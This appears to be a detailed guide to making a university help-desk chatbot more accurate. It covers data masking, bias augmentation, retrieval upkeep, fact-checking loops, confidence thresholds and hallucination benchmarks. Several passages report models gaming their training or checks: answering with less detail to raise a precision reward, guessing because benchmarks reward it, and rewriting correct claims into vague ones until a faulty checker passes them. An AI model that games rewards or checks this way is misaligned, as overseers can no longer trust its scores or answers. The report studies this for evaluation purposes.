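A tool can also reach high recall by masking too much. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) therefore scores four tool designs on the personal data they find and on the ordinary business terms they leave unmasked. Masking too much can also erase minority groups from the data. If the university masks every mention of religion or sexual orientation because both can be sensitive, its page about the Muslim prayer room will no longer show whom the room is for.

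A model trained on data in which placeholders have replaced personal details can reproduce those placeholders in its answers, as Furukawa and Oprea (2026) found in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They masked medical and legal conversations with Presidio, fine-tuned models on them, and gave the models tasks that legitimately required personal details, such as editing a document the user had supplied. The models trained on masked data answered without placeholders in only 64.3% of medical turns and 84.8% of legal turns, compared with 100% for models trained on the original data. General measures of quality barely changed, so an operator that relied on them would have missed the problem. Presidio also left nearly half of the mentions of locations in the data and removed some medication quantities because it misidentified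 them as dates of birth.

Realistic made-up details would avoid the placeholders, but the chatbot might then repeat an invented phone number as fact. Whichever replacement the university chooses, it should check the fine-tuned chatbot's answers for stray placeholders and invented details, and include some test tasks that require real details.

To check that masking made the chatbot safer, the university can add records of fictitious students to the data before masking it. It then fine-tunes one copy of the model on the masked data and another on the unmasked data, and asks both copies for the fictitious students' details. It should also ask the model the same questions before any fine-tuning, because a model can often guess a detail such as a common city without having memorised it.

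### Balancing gender associations

If "nurse" mostly appears near "she" in the training text, a model will learn the association. Gender-swapped augmentation adds a copy of each sentence with the gendered words exchanged, so "the nurse said she was late" also appears as "the nurse said he was late". If a dataset has 9,000 sentences in which a nurse is "she" and 1,000 in which a nurse is "he", adding a swapped copy of each sentence gives 10,000 of both.

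In an early experiment, reported in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), Jieyu Zhao and colleagues tested programs that work out which person a pronoun refers to. Their 3,160 test sentences paired occupations with pronouns that either matched or contradicted gender stereotypes. On the harder type of sentence, one neural system scored 76.0 when the pronoun matched the stereotype and 49.4 when it didn't. The researchers retrained the system on data with names replaced by placeholders and gendered words swapped, and also gave it less biased word representations. The gap shrank from 26.6 points to 1.1, while the score on a standard test fell from 67.7 to 66.3. Because the researchers combined these changes, the improvement can't be attributed to swapping alone.

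Many sentences don't survive swapping:

- "She gave birth in June" becomes "he gave birth in June".
- "Mary said she was late" becomes "Mary said he was late" unless the program also changes the name.
- "Her" has to become "him" in some sentences and "his" in others.
- "In 1918, British women over 30 gained the vote" becomes a false claim about men.

The last error is the most worrying, because a fix for stereotypes would teach the model a falsehood. A program can skip sentences about named people, childbirth or history, but it will miss some. Pairs such as "he" and "she" also leave out people who use neither.

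Counting pronouns near each occupation confirms that the gender-swapping program ran, but the counts will balance even if half of the new sentences are nonsense. People should also read a few hundred randomly chosen swaps and record how many are ungrammatical or false.

Adding pronoun-swapped copies of sentences also works against deduplication. Each copy is nearly identical to the original, so it can make the chatbot more likely to memorise whatever the two share, such as a phone number. If near-duplicates are removed afterwards, the new copies may be deleted and the balance lost. It is better to deduplicate first and then swap the pronouns in a random half of the sentences in place, which balances them on average without adding text.

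The 2018 result is weak evidence about today's chatbots because it concerns pronouns in a much smaller system. The salary gaps that Born and colleagues found in 2026 appeared in long pieces of advice, and they may depend on links between first names and pay that swapping a list of gendered words doesn't change. If the university fine-tunes on swapped data, it needs to compare the chatbot's advice for paired male and female names before and after.

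Deleting offensive text can also remove text by and about the people it is meant to protect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined the list of banned words used to filter web pages for the C4 dataset. The list removed about 42% of documents in African American English, compared with about 6% of those in White-aligned English, and was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Before applying such a filter, an operator should compare how much text it would remove for each group.

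### Maintaining retrieval documents

For an operator that rents its model, the retrieval documents are usually the best place to start. Once the operator corrects a page and the search index updates, the chatbot can use the new version without retraining.

Each page in the university's collection should have an owner, an effective date and a review date. Retrieval systems usually cut pages into short passages, so a passage listing a fee from the middle of a page won't include a date from the top. The software should therefore attach both dates to every passage it gives the model.

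Near-duplicate detection can help find contradictions, but it shouldn't delete anything automatically. This year's fee page and last year's may share every word except the fee. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a training set that keeps only the first copy of each repeated passage. Applied to a handbook, that rule could keep the old fee and delete the new one. Contradictions between differently worded pages are harder to find. Staff can look for them by reading everything the search returns for each of the 200 most common questions, then decide which page is right.

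Some old pages still apply. A student who enrolled in 2023 may still be subject to that year's degree rules, and deleting those rules would leave the chatbot to guess or to apply the wrong year's. Such pages need labels showing who they cover. Pages that no longer apply to anyone can go to an archive that the chatbot cannot search.

The search software should enforce access rules by discarding any file the logged-in user has no right to open before the model sees it. This is more reliable than instructing the model to keep files confidential. Permissions copied into the search index can also go out of date. If a student stops working in the admissions office in June but the index doesn't refresh its permissions until September, the chatbot can show applicants' files to that student all summer.

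Staff should check the cleaning by querying the search index directly, because a page deleted from the website may still be in the index. They can look for withdrawn pages, count pages without an owner or a date, and run searches from test accounts with different access rights.

The behaviour check needs questions whose answers have changed. If the chatbot gives the old answer to 30 of 100 such questions before the clean-up and to 4 afterwards, staff should look at what the search returned for those four. If the results include an old page, the clean-up missed it. If they include only the current page, the old answer probably came from the model's own training, and cleaning the handbook further won't remove it. The university should also ask 100 questions whose answers have not changed, to find out whether it deleted a page that students still need.

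## Reducing fabricated answers with retrieval, training and answer checking

Retrieval gives the model documents before it answers. Even correct documents prevent wrong answers only if the chatbot finds the right passage and sticks to it. Training for factual accuracy changes the model so that it makes fewer false claims to begin with. Answer checking compares a finished draft with the sources and rewrites whatever conflicts with them. Operators often combine these fixes, which makes it hard to tell which one is reducing fabricated answers.

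### Retrieval

Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, built several chatbots that advise consumers in India on their legal rights. The simplest version follows the usual steps:

1. The model rewrites the user's latest message so that it makes sense on its own. "What about part-time?" might become "What is the fee deadline for part-time students?"
2. Software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this list with those of all the stored passages. The measure is cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
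3. The software selects the closest passages, four in this case.
4. The model writes an answer from those passages and the conversation so far.

Many chatbots also cite the passages they used. An early mistake carries through to the answer. For example, if the rewritten question drops "part-time", the search returns the full-time page and the model accurately repeats the wrong deadline from it.

If the software logs which passages reached the model, the university can see when the search missed a document. To measure how often this happens, it can write 200 questions, note which page answers each one, and count how often the search fails to return that page. It can then give the model the right page by hand and ask the questions again. If 30 answers are wrong with the ordinary search and 8 are still wrong with the right page supplied, the search accounts for about 22 of the errors.

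In the other eight cases the model had the page but still got the answer wrong, perhaps because it relied on its training data. Staff can test for this by changing a deadline from 1 May to 9 May in a private copy of the handbook and asking the chatbot for the date. If the chatbot still answers 1 May, it is not using the page, and its correct answers about the real handbook may become wrong when the real deadline changes.

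A less obvious citation failure is a source that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. *HalluHard* (2026) tests for this with 950 difficult questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Models have to cite sources for their factual claims and then answer two follow-up questions. A model grader searches the web, opens the cited material and checks whether it supports up to five randomly chosen claims per answer. This sampling makes it harder for a model to look accurate just by claiming less. For coding, the grader judges the whole answer.

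The benchmark's results for two models, with and without web search, give the percentage of claims (or of whole answers, for coding) that were hallucinated:

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
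| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average of the configurations tested. Newer models have since replaced both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking, and the test questions are much harder than most help desk questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the university's chatbot will perform. The differences between rows are more useful. Search roughly halved the average for Opus 4.5 but did not visibly help GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases or Opus 4.5 on coding, where the small increases could be chance. An operator that looked only at the average would not know that search had failed to help with one of its subjects.

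For the research questions, *HalluHard* also separates faulty references, such as papers that don't exist, from claims that the cited source doesn't support. Search cut faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Unsupported claims fell proportionally less, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5.

The two kinds of failure overlap, because an invented paper can't support a claim. Removing the overlap leaves the claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. These made up about 47% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims without search and 46% with it, as calculated from the published rates. For Opus 4.5, they fell from about 45% to 23% with search. *HalluHard* attributes the gap between the models to their choice of sources, because GPT cited research papers more often and the models could not open PDF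 files from the links they found.

When the university tests its citations, someone, or a grader that people have validated, has to open the cited page and look for the claim. A script that only checked whether sources exist would have shown a 77% improvement from search for GPT-5.2-thinking, but hallucinated claims on the same questions fell by 30%.

The test should also include follow-up questions. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, probably because the model builds on its own earlier text. In coding conversations, however, models hallucinated less in later turns, as users' requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

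### Training for factual accuracy

Developers usually train for accuracy with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the model from drifting too far in pursuit of the reward, training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets how strongly the original model holds it back.

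To compute a reward for factual accuracy, a program splits the answer into individual claims, searches for evidence on each and counts how many the evidence supports. The simplest reward is precision, the share of claims that are supported. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that a model can raise this score by giving less detail.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that tries to prevent this by adding credit for the number of supported claims and for relevance, which another model judges. An invented example shows why the size of that credit is hard to choose. Suppose that each supported claim earns a bonus of 0.05, and leave relevance aside:

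| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Medium | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Long | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 1.40 |

Training that rewards only precision favours the short answer, which may leave out half of what the student needs. Adding the bonus makes it favour the long one, which contains six unsupported claims. The relevance score discourages padding with true but useless facts, but it doesn't discourage false claims that are on topic. Whatever setting the developer chooses, they are deciding how many omissions are as bad as one false claim.

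*Only Say What You Know* also describes an all-or-nothing reward based on checking the answer against retrieved documents. This removes the incentive to offset one error with many correct claims, but it favours short answers, which have fewer chances to contain an error.

Checking claims is also slow, and reinforcement learning needs scores for many answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) speeds up checking by having a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, check claims against a copy of Wikipedia, then training smaller models on its verdicts. The smaller models can score a claim without looking anything up, but they may learn the large model's mistakes and pass them on to the chatbot. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains the checker itself, rewarding it for finding the right evidence as well as reaching the right verdict, so that lucky guesses get a lower reward.

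This training does not teach a model the university's late fees, which are not on Wikipedia. A model that now answers more accurately from memory may be no better at answering from a handbook page. When the vendor offers a version with "improved factuality", the university can test the old and new versions on the same questions, with the same pages and instructions, and count both errors and missing facts in the answers.

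### Checking an answer claim by claim

Answer checking starts with a finished draft, which a model splits into separate claims. For example, "Enrolment closes on 1 May and late applicants pay £50" contains two claims. Software retrieves passages for each claim, and a second model, the checker, labels the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. A model then rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims. The cycle repeats until the checker labels no claim as refuted or the software reaches a limit.

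In most evaluations of such systems, researchers assume the checker is right. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested that assumption in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* by auditing every claim their checker refuted in first drafts.

Researchers wrote 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. Of these, 100 described patients from published case reports and 60 asked for specific facts, and an experienced internist approved them all. GPT-5.4 answered each question in six or seven sentences without seeing the guidelines, so that errors would occur naturally. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answers into claims and checked each guideline claim against five passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the answer if needed, up to three times.

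The researchers compared four ways of retrieving evidence. The coarse version kept each table or section of the guidelines as one passage. The atomic version split tables so that each recommendation became its own passage. The other two also used atomic passages, but one searched only the relevant guideline and the other only the relevant section of it. All four started from the same draft, so any difference came from retrieval or the steps after it. With three repeats, this gave 1,920 final answers.

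| Retrieval version | Claims refuted in first drafts | Share that were truly false | Distinct false claims caught, of 59 | Loops ending with nothing refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 141 | 44.7% | 42 | 86.0% |
| Atomic | 154 | 46.8% | 42 | 89.5% |
| Atomic, right guideline only | 157 | 45.2% | 43 | 85.2% |
| Atomic, right section only | 154 | 50.6% | 47 | 95.1% |

In 85% to 95% of cases, the checker found nothing wrong with the system's final answer (last column). Searching only the right section worked best, but the researchers knew which section each question came from, and a chatbot would have to work that out.

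Even in the best version, only about half of the claims the checker refuted were false. Across all four versions it refuted 606 claims, and the audit found that only 284 contradicted the guidelines. The checker was wrong about another 235, which agreed with the guidelines. The remaining 87 were correct according to some other source or followed a different edition of the guidelines.

Many of the 606 were repeats of one claim in several runs. Grouping them left 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were false and 75 were correct claims that the checker had refuted by mistake. Their fates were as follows:

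| Outcome | 59 false claims | 75 correct claims refuted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened until the checker accepted it | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted at the limit | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The system corrected 38 false claims but introduced errors into 15 correct ones, or about two new errors for every five corrections. When the checker wrongly refutes a claim, the rewriting model can follow its instructions only by making the answer worse, by changing a correct number, for example, or making the sentence too vague to refute.

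An answer that passes the checker after being rewritten may still be wrong, and the original may even have been right. The number of loops that end with a pass measures how often the rewriting model satisfies the checker, not how accurate its answers are, so it is misleading for an operator to report it as a success rate.

Masimov and colleagues describe a roughly tenfold reduction, from 284 false claims in the system's drafts to 32 final answers with genuine errors, or 1.7% of answers. However, this compares claims with answers. Those 32 answers contained 49 genuine errors, so the reduction is closer to sixfold when counting individual errors in both cases. The correction step introduced 17 of the 49.

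That figure also leaves out false claims that the checker did not refute. The internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, and the researchers estimated from this that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That is about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims, more than the 284 errors that the checker caught. If rewriting left those 452 unchanged, as the instructions required, the total number of false claims fell from about 736 to about 501. By this rough estimate, the system removed a third of the false claims, though the interval allows for anything from a fifth to three fifths.

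This fix is still useful, and parts of it are easy to improve. Most of the errors were close to the correct answer, such as a threshold of 175 beats a minute where the guideline has 170. According to the researchers, a program that compared numbers and the strength of recommendations with the source would have caught four of the five errors in the internist's sample. A university whose handbook is full of dates and fees could add a similar check with little effort.

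Repeating the check catches more false claims but also wrongly refutes more true ones. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 false claims, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Claims that the checker refuted under all four retrieval versions were false 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims refuted under only one. It therefore seems sensible to send a claim to a person after one refutation and to rewrite it automatically only if several checks refute it. When reviewing accepted claims, staff can start with those on which a second model gives a different verdict. In the blind review, 3 of 11 such claims were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 others.

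The experiment cost about 1.7 cents per final answer, which would come to roughly $3,300 a month for the university's 200,000 handbook answers, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Expert time is scarcer. A single internist confirmed all the labels in this study, and a second might have disagreed with some.

### Comparing whole chatbot designs

Operators need to know whether checking answers works better than a simpler fix. Anaokar and colleagues compared five chatbot designs, all using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The first was a plain retrieval chatbot, and the second added an instruction to stay within the retrieved text. EditorBot revised each draft answer in one further step, while FactChecker split the draft into claims and checked them. AgentBot divided the work among four roles modelled on a law office: receptionist, paralegal, lawyer and drafter.

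A language model played the customer in simulated conversations, and an automatic detector counted serious hallucinations. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with 30 conversations per design.

| Design | Hallucinations per turn, all turns pooled | Hallucinations per turn, averaged by conversation | Conversations with any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0.82 | 0.79 | 18 |
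| Stricter instruction | 0.77 | 0.89 | 19 |
| FactChecker | 0.59 | 0.59 | 15 |
| EditorBot | 0.45 | 0.47 | 17 |
| AgentBot | 0.42 | 0.43 | 14 |

AgentBot halved the hallucinations per turn, but the number of affected conversations fell only from 18 to 14, which could easily be chance. The stricter instruction gave slightly better results under one averaging method and slightly worse results under the other. The evidence also doesn't support ranking EditorBot above FactChecker, because FactChecker had fewer hallucinations by one measure and more by the other.

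The detector's mistakes are another reason to doubt the hallucination counts. When people reviewed its output on the plain chatbot's conversations, only about 55% of the passages it flagged were real hallucinations. It once flagged an email address the user had supplied. The detector flags statements that the retrieved documents don't support, and EditorBot and FactChecker remove much the same thing. They could therefore lower the count partly by deleting harmless remarks that the detector would have flagged by mistake. People would need to label conversations from all five designs to rule this out.

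### Isolating what each fix contributes

The surest way to find out what a fix does is to switch it off and rerun the same questions with everything else unchanged. Both settings need several runs, because a single comparison could show a difference due entirely to chance. In the cardiology study, of the false claims that a retrieval version caught, it caught only about 12% in all three runs.

When two fixes prevent some of the same errors, switching off one at a time can understate how much each helps. Suppose that 10% of the university's answers are wrong with neither retrieval nor checking, 4% with retrieval alone, 5% with checking alone and 3.5% with both. Switching off the checker while retrieval is on raises the error rate by only half a percentage point, although checking alone would cut the rate from 10% to 5%. Testing all four combinations shows this overlap. The university can then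 decide whether the half-point reduction justifies the extra delay and the correct claims that rewriting will spoil.

| Fix | Test that isolates its contribution | Side effect to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Turn search off, then run again with the right page supplied by hand | Private or outdated text in answers |
| Search limited to one section | Remove the limit | Missed pages when the software picks the wrong section |
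| Instruction to stay within the documents | Delete only that instruction | Refusals when the documents do contain the answer |
| Required citations | Remove the requirement | Genuine sources that don't support the claim |
| Factuality training | Swap in the earlier model version | Required facts missing from answers |
| Claim checking and rewriting | Turn checking off, and compare each saved draft with its final version | Correct claims made wrong or vague |
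| Separate roles for parts of the task | Use one general chatbot with the same documents | Longer answers and slower replies |

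## Signalling uncertainty and checking that the signal is accurate

Some answers will be wrong even with retrieval and answer checking. A chatbot can limit the harm by declining questions it would probably get wrong, or by warning users that an answer may be mistaken. Either way, the operator needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct, and has to check after release that the estimate is still accurate.

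### Estimating and showing confidence

A language model gives a probability to every token it might write next, and some vendors give these probabilities to their customers. To score a whole word, software can average the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities and exponentiate the result, as Villavicencio, Pan and Wang did in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). A word of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. These probabilities depend on wording as well as facts. When stating a deadline, a model may split its probability between "1 May" and "May 1" even if it gives almost none to any other date.

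Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to give a date only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Scattered answers like these are a good sign of guessing, but agreement doesn't prove an answer is right. A chatbot that retrieves last year's fee page will give the same wrong fee every time.

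The operator can also ask the model how confident it is, or train a separate predictor on answers that people have labelled. The predictor might use the token probabilities, the match between the question and the retrieved page, or the model's internal activity. An operator that rents its model usually can't see that internal activity.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared several of these signals in four models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, but it still helped to predict when a model would decline to answer. The models' internal activity held more information than either. Strengthening the internal confidence signal in one model made it decline less often, and weakening the signal made it decline more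 often. Models therefore have some usable information about their own uncertainty, but extracting it is difficult in practice.

A simple agreement check can prevent many errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

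| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. GPT-5's errors fell by 30 points and its correct answers by 7, while Gemini 3 Pro's errors fell by 19 points and its correct answers by 10. Newer models have replaced these, but the trade-off remains.

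Declining to answer protects even users who ignore warnings, but it also withholds some good answers. The chatbot can instead hedge ("I think the deadline is 1 May"), give its confidence as a percentage, or refer the user to the handbook page or a member of staff. A model's own hedges are hard to interpret. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people's expressions of doubt reflect factors such as their prior knowledge and speaking habits, while a model's reflect the conversation, biases in its data and its later training. An operator that wants hedges should therefore have the software add them when the confidence estimate is low.

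### When to answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero only if the probability p of being correct is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) Answering at 80% confidence earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and answering at 70% loses 0.2. At exactly 75%, answering and declining both average zero.

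The operator chooses t based on how bad a wrong answer would be. The university might use 0.9 for deadlines, so that one wrong answer cancels out nine correct ones, and 0.5 for suggestions about where to study.

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that developers choose and tune models by such scores, and so end up with models that guess.

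They also explain why models guess. A model learns to predict text, and no pattern in the text reveals a stranger's birthday. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. It could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but ordinary scoring doesn't reward that.

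The 2026 paper extends OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with its successor, GPT-5-mini, by also testing both models with instructions to guess if unsure. Without those instructions, o4-mini again had the higher accuracy, with 20.6% correct to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%, but it gave far more wrong answers (76.8% to 20.8%). With them, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% correct and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it declined to answer more often, even though it could answer at least as many questions correctly.

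*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination but doesn't separate their effects by experiment. Training experiments offer some support for the role of incentives. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), models that lost points for errors during training learned to say "I don't know" on logic puzzles. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining can cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Besides benchmark scores, human ratings used in training can also reward confidence, since raters often prefer confident answers, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

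Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, objects on commercial grounds in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucination but spoil the user experience. Xing argues that users want a confident answer to any question, and that estimating a model's certainty takes extra computing. This may well be true of a general-purpose chatbot, but the objection is weaker for a help desk, where a student who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer will complain more than one whom the chatbot sends to the registry.

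Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. Models follow such instructions only loosely. The four models in their 2026 test declined more as the stated penalty rose, but without the agreement check all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that on hard questions models kept answering under high penalties even when their stated confidence implied that they should decline. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites evidence that an instruction to abstain can change a model's behaviour more than the size of the penalty does.

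An operator therefore shouldn't write "answer only if you are 75% sure" into the instructions and assume that the chatbot applies that threshold. It is safer to have software compare a confidence estimate with a cutoff and withhold the answer if the estimate is below the cutoff.

### Measuring calibration and choosing a cutoff

Confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. To measure this, evaluators sort answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

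Suppose the university labels 1,000 answers to handbook questions before release, and finds that 40 are wrong:

| Confidence level | Average confidence | Answers | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 98% | 800 | 8 | 99% | 1 point |
| Medium | 90% | 150 | 12 | 92% | 2 points |
| Low | 80% | 50 | 20 | 60% | 20 points |

The calibration error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.1 percentage points. This low average hides a serious problem in the low bin. With t = 0.75, the chatbot should answer when its confidence is 80%, but the 50 answers in that bin score 30 − 3 × 20 = −30 points. The university should compare t with the accuracy it measured in each bin.

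A confidence signal can have a low calibration error and still not help users find wrong answers. For example, a chatbot that is right 96% of the time and reports 96% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Evaluators measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Temperature scaling, a common correction, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. Kumaran and colleagues note that it can improve calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order of confidence.

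The most useful graph for choosing a cutoff plots the error rate against the share of questions answered. The table above gives three points on this curve. If the chatbot answers only at high confidence, it answers 80% of questions and gets 1.0% of those wrong. If it also answers at medium confidence, it answers 95% and gets 2.1% of those wrong. If it answers every question, it gets 4.0% wrong.

The university promised to cut faulty answers from 4% to 2% while declining at most 1 percentage point more questions. If the chatbot declines whenever its confidence is low, it nearly reaches the 2% target but exceeds the limit on refusals. It turns away 5% of questions, including 30 in every 1,000 that it would have answered correctly. Even if the confidence signal were perfect and all ten extra refusals allowed per 1,000 questions prevented an error, 30 errors would remain in 990 answers, or 3.0%.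 The university therefore needs to make the answers more accurate or renegotiate the limit.

### When the questions change

Suppose the university declines at low confidence and answers the rest. In September, it introduces a fee waiver with many exceptions, and students ask about little else. A new sample of 1,000 questions, including the draft answers that the software withheld, looks like this:

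| Confidence level | Questions | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 12 | 98% |
| Medium | 300 | 90 | 70% |
| Low | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The cutoff hasn't moved, but 102 of the 900 answers that students receive (11.3%) are now wrong, compared with 2.1% before release. If confidence at each level is the same as before, the calibration error has risen from 2.1 to 9.0 points.

Part of the increase comes from harder questions. If each level had kept its old accuracy, the shift towards medium confidence would have raised the error rate to 3.3%, and the cutoff would still have been right. Most of the increase comes from the fall in accuracy at medium confidence, from 92% to 70%. Because 70% is below t = 0.75, the chatbot should now decline medium-confidence questions too.

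Some methods for setting a cutoff guarantee mathematically that the average error will stay below a chosen limit. The guarantee in *Pause and Reflect* (2026), for example, assumes that new questions are exchangeable with those used to set the cutoff, meaning roughly that both come from the same mix. At a help desk, this assumption fails whenever the rules change.

### Reading the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

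Operators comparing models will often come across AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, to measure both what models know and whether they recognise gaps in their knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" has an unusual denominator:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

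The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly. In the 2026 results for short factual questions, the rate is 20.8 / 84.0 = 25% for GPT-5-mini, which got 21% of all questions wrong, and 76.8 / 79.4 = 97% for o4-mini, which got 77% wrong.

The gap between the hallucination rate and the share of questions answered wrongly grows as models improve. In the latest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (December 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads with 79% correct and a net score (percentage correct minus percentage wrong) of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 57% (12 divided by 21). Someone who takes this to mean that 57% of its answers are false will overestimate its errors by a factor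 of almost five.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. In a June 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 1%, for a model with about a billion weights. A model that answers very few questions correctly can still have a low rate if it usually declines to answer the rest, so the rate should always appear next to accuracy.

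Models have improved quickly on the benchmark. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, leading models had net scores only slightly above 0. The current version drops questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so comparing an old score with a new one understates the improvement.

Leaderboards have also begun to reward models for declining to answer. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's main index and the non-hallucination rate 5%. With those weights, a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate raises its score by guessing once more only if the guess is more than about 67% likely to be right.

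None of these rates can be compared with the share of ChatGPT responses that had a major error or with the university's 4%, because those two figures are percentages of all answers and concern different questions.

### Do users act on the signal?

Apart from declining to answer, a chatbot's signals of uncertainty work only if people respond to them, and the recent experiments are discouraging. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. Some answers were badly wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Participants saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with hedged or confident wording, or no signal.

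On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked low confidence at 3.62. Actual correctness made a similarly small difference, with correct answers rated 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of signal no longer affected their trust. The participants were judging someone else's conversation and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less attentive than a student with a fee to pay.

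Eight chatbot users interviewed by Warren and colleagues disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the source. One said that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, so she wouldn't need to. A label that gives the action to take, such as "Check this date with the registry", avoids this ambiguity.

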